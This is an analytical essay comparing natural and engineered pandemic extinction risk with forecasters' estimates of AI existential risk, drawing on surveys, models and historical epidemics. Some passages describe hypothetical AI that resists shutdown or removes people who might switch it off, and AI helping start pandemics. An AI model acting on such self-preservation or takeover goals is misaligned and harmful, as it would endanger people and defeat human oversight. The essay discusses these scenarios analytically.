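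### Could a contagious AIDS evolve?

Bostrom's question about an AIDS as contagious as the common cold depends partly on whether natural selection would produce such a disease. Discover's *Where Will the Next Pandemic Emerge?* explains that a microbe persists only if each victim infects at least one more on average. Symptoms that shed many microbes can help it spread, but they may also kill the patient sooner and leave less time to infect others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) counts this trade-off among the reasons to doubt that a natural disease could kill everyone, because it tends to work against the most lethal strains.

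AIDS is an awkward case for this argument. Untreated patients usually live for years after infection, so the virus loses little by eventually killing them. The same would be true of a virus that spread by coughing for ten years and then killed its host. The trade-off between lethality and spread makes fast killers less likely to spread widely, but it protects less against slow ones. The better reason to think an AIDS-like disease that spreads easily is unlikely is that selection does not favour killing the host, so easy spread and delayed lethality would have to coincide.

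Millett and Snyder-Beattie report that no known disease combines the worst levels of contagiousness, lethality, resistance to treatment and global reach, although individual diseases come close to the worst level of each. Rabies and septicaemic plague kill nearly all untreated patients. The 1918 flu reached almost every human community, and chickenpox and one of the herpes viruses can infect more than 95% of a population.

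A disease that did combine them would run into another difficulty, which is that transmission falls as potential victims die. In the simplest textbook model, everyone mixes freely and each infected person would infect R others if nobody had yet caught the disease. The fraction of people who are never infected, s, then satisfies

s = e^(−R(1−s)).

If R is 2, about a fifth of the population escapes infection. If R is 5, 0.7% escape, or 56 million people out of 8 billion. If R is 10, about 360,000 escape. The expected number of people left falls below one only when R reaches about 23, and estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually lie between 12 and 18. The model also assumes that every infected person dies, that nobody hides and that no community is out of reach, all of which raise the death toll. But it leaves out the possibility that a pathogen could also live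 in animals or last a long time outside the body, and so reach the remaining people without a human carrier.

Isolated communities are the obvious place to look for survivors, but they tend to suffer worse epidemics if a disease reaches them. *Population isolation predicts the severity of historical human epidemics* describes this pattern in many species and attributes it to isolated populations' limited contact with pathogens. Some of the worst human losses on record fit the pattern. Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite Native American peoples exposed to European diseases, including the Massachusett, who lost 86% of their population, the Quiripi-Unquachog, who lost 95%, and the Western Abenaki, who lost 98%.

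A worldwide loss of 98% would still leave 160 million people. The Abenaki met several unfamiliar diseases at once, brought by a larger population that had long lived with them. It is hard to see how the whole species could repeat that experience. A reader remarked in the discussion of *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an online analysis of epidemic deaths since 1500, that humanity today has no such outside population to meet. Contact between continents lets new diseases spread faster, but it has also removed the conditions behind some of the deadliest epidemics of the past.

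Disease has wiped out other species, but rarely, and most of the recorded cases are amphibians. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention just one mammal, a rat on Christmas Island, and Thorstad stresses how small and remote the island is. A single outbreak can kill every member of a species confined to one island, while humans live on every continent. The rat's extinction shows that disease can wipe out a mammal, but it is a poor guide to the odds for a species as numerous and widespread as ours.

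Someone designing a pathogen does not have to wait for lethal traits to coincide by chance. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point to experiments that made viruses more contagious, more lethal or harder to treat, and to studies suggesting that incubation time and survival outside the body can also be altered. Nobody has combined all of these traits in one agent. Soviet weapons scientists worked on several of them, but an expert quoted by Thorstad judged that over 20 years they "really didn't get that far" towards agents that met every requirement of a useful weapon. A designed pathogen would also have to keep spreading until nobody was left, but it would start evolving once it was released, and a milder strain that spread better might displace it.

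### From large pandemics to extinction

Researchers can estimate the chance of pandemics on the scale of COVID-19 with some confidence. In a 2021 analysis of 400 years of outbreaks, Marco Marani of the University of Padua and his colleagues put the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at about 2%, and of one like the 1918 flu at between 0.3% and 1.9%, according to Medical Xpress' *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought* (2021). They expected new outbreaks to become about three times as likely within a few decades.

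Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a chapter written for the *Disease Control Priorities* series, relied on simulation instead. They ran 100,000 versions of "next year", with millions of outbreaks spreading through a model of the world's population, its travel and its medical defences. Their results for influenza and coronaviruses were:

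| Measure | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Average deaths per year | 2.5 million |
| Yearly chance of at least 10 million deaths | 4.2% |
| Yearly chance of at least 100 million deaths | 0.6% |
| Deaths in a 1-in-1,000-year event, or worse | 220 million, or 2.8% of the population |

Most of this average comes from rare, very large pandemics. About half of the simulated events kill roughly 120 people each, while the 1.4% that kill more than 50 million account for 68% of all deaths. Averages based on historical records are similarly skewed. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises another estimate, of 3.3 million deaths a year, because the 1918 flu alone raises it almost tenfold. Madhav and her co-authors regard their own figure as a lower bound, since they left out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, HIV and diseases still unknown to science.

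Extinction would be about 36 times as deadly as their 1-in-1,000-year event, and the model was not built for events that deadly. The authors warn that their assumptions about behaviour may fail in a massive pandemic. Governments might impose quarantines strict enough to stop it, or society might collapse and many more people might die. Their published error margins measure only how much the results vary between samples of simulated years, so they don't include this uncertainty.

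Extending a curve through past epidemics does not solve the problem. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* fits a Pareto distribution, a standard curve for rare extremes, to Marani's data. Under this curve, the chance that deaths in a year exceed a fraction x of the world's population is (m/x)^α, where the data determine m and α. Extinction means x = 1, so its yearly chance is m^α. The result depends heavily on which years are included. Fitting the curve to all years in which epidemics killed at least 1.31% of humanity gives 0.08%, or about 1 in 1,200, while fitting it to only the two worst years gives about 1 in 10^34.

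Those two years are 1519 and 1520, when diseases from Europe were spreading in the Americas. The estimate that 10.3% of humanity died in 1520 also depends on the author's assumption that records captured only about 6% of deaths at that time, which multiplied the recorded toll roughly sixteenfold. Whichever years are included, the curve would not account for remote communities or people with rare genetic resistance, whose survival has little effect on the death toll until almost everyone else is dead.

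In an extrapolation left out of their paper, Marani's team calculated that a pandemic able to eliminate all human life was statistically likely within 12,000 years. If that means a rate of about 1 in 12,000 a year, and the rate had always been the same, humanity's chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been roughly 1 in 17 million. IFLScience's *Pandemics are common and we can expect many more, study suggests* notes the conflict with humanity's long survival and mentions a possible explanation, also raised by Manheim and Baum, that people were mostly too dispersed for infections to take hold. The simpler explanation is that 400 years of data, in which no pandemic came close to killing everyone, cannot support the calculation.

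Thorstad makes a similar complaint about Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000 by 2100. Ord argued that the fossil record still makes a high risk of extinction unlikely, and that most of the remaining risk comes from permanent collapse. Thorstad replies that Ord needs to show that collapse is that likely and would be permanent, but gives no argument for either. He adds that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include even one existential catastrophe.

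A reader objected that the right comparison is with 10,000 different natural pandemics, some of which might kill more than half or even 90% of those infected. The objection is fair, since COVID-19 killed far less than 5%. But it doesn't justify Ord's figure, because nobody knows how often such a pandemic would occur or how often civilisation would fail to recover from it. Thorstad suggests that some existential risks are as small as 1 in 10 billion or far smaller, but he doesn't calculate the risk from natural pandemics, and he would lack the same evidence if he tried.

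## 2008 to 2026: What the comparison says about AI

Although the evidence on natural extinction is thin, several people have published estimates of its probability alongside estimates for AI. In an early example, participants at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford guessed the chances of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the medians in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) and advised readers to treat them skeptically. Ord published his own estimates in *The Precipice* (2020).

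In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. Williams presents the results for disease in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and Hadshar presents those for AI in a companion post. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about AI alone. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average.

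| Estimate | Method and outcome | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Informal survey, medians; extinction before 2100 | 0.05% | 2% | 5% |
| Ord, 2020 | One author's judgement; existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 3.3% (1 in 30) | 10% (1 in 10) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Medians of biorisk experts (disease) and AI experts (AI); fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% | 3% |
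| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Medians; fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 0.38% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Survey of AI researchers, median; extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | – | – | 5% |

The four rows that cover all three dangers have them in the same order as Bostrom's 2002 list, with AI first and natural disease last. The gap between those two is also roughly similar across the rows, with AI estimated to be 100 to 1,000 times as likely as a natural pandemic to end humanity. The estimates of each risk's size differ more, and Ord's figure for AI is 26 times the superforecasters'.

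This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates are not independent. Bostrom co-wrote the 2008 report, Ord was his colleague at Oxford, and the tournament's organisers recruited some of their experts through organisations that work on existential risk. Only seven biorisk experts answered the final questions about extinction. Both groups cut their estimates for natural pathogens about tenfold during the tournament, so they can't have held their original figures very firmly. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, a self-selected audience answered a version of the AI researchers' question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%.

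The figures for natural pandemics do have one outside check, which is humanity's survival so far. The one-in-ten limit based on that record is about 0.1% per century, and all four estimates are below it. The record is no help in choosing between 0.05% and 0.0018%, and modern conditions may make it a less reliable guide, but it does make a figure like 5% hard to defend.

The tournament's participants could also start from the history of epidemics. Williams reports that they most often put the historical chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance by 2100 would be 20% to 24%. The median forecasts for natural pathogens were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biorisk experts, mostly because participants expected medicine and public health to keep improving. Most of them therefore judged that modern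 protections outweigh the risk from modern travel, though they often didn't say how they had weighed the two.

In *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024), Ord reviewed how the risks had changed since he wrote the book. He called the picture mixed for both pandemics and AI and thought that none of his estimates had changed much. Scientists had produced several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, when experts had expected even one to take at least a couple of years, but governments then spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic. He put the risk from all pandemics at 1 in 30, the same as his estimate for engineered ones, because the natural risk is too small to change the rounded figure.

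### From a billion deaths to extinction

The participants in 2008 also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a million people, and the chance that it would kill at least a billion. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for a billion deaths gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a disaster on that scale was to kill everyone.

| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Extinction ÷ 1 billion dead |
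|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 100 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 5 |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 1 |

Natural pandemics were the most likely of the three to kill a million people and by far the least likely to kill everyone. A pathogen spreads more slowly as it runs out of people to infect, so even a natural pandemic that killed a billion people would probably leave billions alive. A designed pathogen could be deadlier, but it would still have to spread from person to person.

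A superintelligence with the wrong goal, as Bostrom pictured it in 2002, would face no such limit. If it wanted all the matter in the solar system, or wanted to remove anyone who might switch it off, it would have as much reason to kill the last thousand people as the first billion. It could also search for people in remote places, which a virus can't do. Some of the tournament's teams doubted that it would. They argued, in Hadshar's summary, that millions of people live very remotely and that an AI would have little incentive to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them. The 1-in-1 ratio therefore makes sense only for an AI whose goals are incompatible with anyone surviving, and an AI could do enormous harm without such goals.

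Ratios of medians are only suggestive, because the median person on one question may not be the median person on the next. Suppose one person gives AI a 1% chance of killing a billion people and a 0.1% chance of causing extinction, a second gives 5% for both, and a third gives 50% and 5%. Both medians are 5%, which suggests that a billion deaths would always mean extinction, but two of the three people think it would mean extinction only one time in ten. Sandberg and Bostrom also left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

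The 2022 tournament allows a similar comparison, since participants also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period. For natural pathogens, the ratio of extinction to catastrophe was about 1 in 560 among superforecasters and 1 in 85 among biorisk experts. For engineered pathogens it was 1 in 80 and 1 in 3, and for AI it was about 1 in 6 among superforecasters and 1 in 4 among AI experts. Natural pandemics again looked the least likely to lead from catastrophe to extinction. But the forecasts implied that most AI catastrophes would fall short of extinction, and the experts' ratio was no longer higher for AI than for engineered pathogens.

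### Four years of survival with AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so people have lived with widely used AI for about four years. Surviving those years establishes little about the risk from AI. If we set t = 4 in the formula that limits natural risk, e^(−μt), the one-in-ten cutoff gives μ = ln(10)/4 ≈ 0.58 a year. Four years of survival therefore counts against only those rates that would give humanity at least a 44% chance of dying out in any given year. At the one-in-a-million cutoff, the limit rises to about 3.5 a year, which is a 97% chance of extinction within a year.

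Nobody holds views that extreme about the AI of the past four years. Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 over a century is about 0.001 a year, which gave humanity a 99.6% chance of surviving those four years. People would have to survive alongside AI for about 2,200 years to have evidence against Ord's estimate as strong as the evidence that 200,000 years of survival provides against a natural extinction rate of 1 in 87,000 a year. This calculation also assumes that the danger stays constant, although developers keep replacing their systems with more capable ones.

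Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so its t is zero. Since e^0 is 1 whatever μ is, the record rules out no value of μ. A constant yearly rate may also be the wrong model. Bostrom cites work that separates "state" risk, which builds up as long as a condition lasts, from "transition" risk, which people run once when they make a change. If most of the danger comes with the first superintelligent system, years of safe experience with weaker systems are at best indirect evidence about that danger.

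The lack of an upper limit doesn't show that the risk is high. Doctors first used mRNA vaccines widely about six years ago, and the same formula would allow for them to cause extinction at a rate of 0.38 a year. But biologists know how the vaccines work and have no reason to think they could wipe out humanity. The risk from AI also has to be judged from direct evidence.

### The direct case and its critics

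One way to make a direct case is to break the danger into steps and estimate each. Hadshar gives the figures that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used for the period up to 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous: 65%.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but look attractive to use anyway: 40%.
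4. Some of the systems in use do seek power in ways that cause great damage, for example more than $1 trillion: 65%.

Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give a chance of about 14%, and after further steps Carlsmith estimated a 5% chance of existential catastrophe. Splitting the estimate into steps lets critics say which one they reject, though it doesn't make the individual figures any more certain. The 2008 medians have no such breakdown.

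The tournament's participants disagreed about similar steps. Those with low estimates doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time. They also thought that killing everyone would be extremely hard, that people would defend themselves, and that AI would improve security too. Those with high estimates replied that an AI might resist being shut down, would have many possible weapons, including engineered diseases, and might need to succeed only once. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's mind much in four months of discussion.

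On the first of these disagreements, the people who expected rapid progress have been more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the tournament's forecasts on four AI benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and AI experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3%.

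In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. But Todd also noted that most forecasters had correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by then.

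Faster AI progress raises estimates of extinction risk less than one might expect. Carlsmith's 5% would become 7.7% if his first step were certain. When the tournament's organisers asked participants to assume that by 2070 AI could fully replace human labour at low cost, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered this question. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what advanced AI would do, and benchmark scores are poor evidence about that. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, so the superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't show that their estimates of extinction risk are too low.

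Other critics object to the attention that extinction receives. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* relays the complaint that speculation about the future distracts people from the harm AI already does, including discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights. For RAi UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, researchers read thousands of written answers from people in the field and found that most of the worries expressed were more immediate than extinction. This is good evidence about what AI researchers care about, but it doesn't contradict the 5% median in the 2023 survey, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 1 in 20 and still spend more time worrying about problems that are already here.

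There is also direct evidence about how well people can control current AI systems. More than 100 experts contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the report's finding that AI systems still fail unpredictably, for instance by making up information or writing faulty code, and that no combination of current methods prevents this entirely. AI agents could make such failures worse because they act with less supervision, which gives people less chance to step in. These findings support one part of Bostrom's 2002 scenario, that developers may not get the behaviour they intended, but they fall far short of showing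 that an AI system would try to kill everyone and be able to do it.

Forecasters largely expect AI to cause serious harm of some kind. In a May and June 2026 survey, published by the institute in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The superforecasters' low figure for extinction in 2022 therefore doesn't reflect a general belief that AI is harmless.

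### AI as a cause of pandemics

In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern AI, signed a one-sentence statement. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement in full.

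The statement is about priorities and gives no probabilities. The word "pandemics" covers both natural and engineered ones, although by the estimates above, engineered pandemics are between 6 and 330 times as likely as natural ones to end humanity. The statement also doesn't mention that AI might help someone start a pandemic. Ord explains that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but as more people become able to, it becomes more likely that one of them will want to. Biotechnology was already becoming easier to use, and he thinks language models are speeding this up.

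The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* attempts to measure the effect. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving problems in laboratory experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

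The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. They put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also made it harder for users to get around their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

A good test score may overstate how much AI helps in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how access to language models affects laboratory skills. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates for 2028 after seeing the results. Superforecasters had predicted those results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts had. According to Inside Privacy, the International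 AI Safety Report leaves open how much AI raises the real-world risk of biological weapons, because there are practical barriers to making them.

All of this research concerns epidemics far too small to threaten the species. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would kill 1 in 80,000 people worldwide. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1%, which would mean 12,000 more deaths in an average year. Madhav and her co-authors put the average for influenza and coronaviruses at 2.5 million deaths a year, about 200 times as many. On these figures, natural pandemics remain a much greater danger to life in an average year, even if engineered ones are the greater danger to humanity's survival.

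AI might also help prevent pandemics, and Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence would not be safe either, because humanity would still face existential risk that "looks set to increase" as other powerful technologies emerge. But his 2026 models take the chance that AI kills everyone as an input and test how large a chance would be worth accepting. That threshold depends heavily on the reward. It falls from 97% to 33% if success would raise remaining life expectancy to 60 years instead of 1,400.

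In a note on the paper that presents these models, Bostrom says he had also planned to work out which timing would minimise existential risk, his subject in 2002. He left that for future work, which he says "might never get done".
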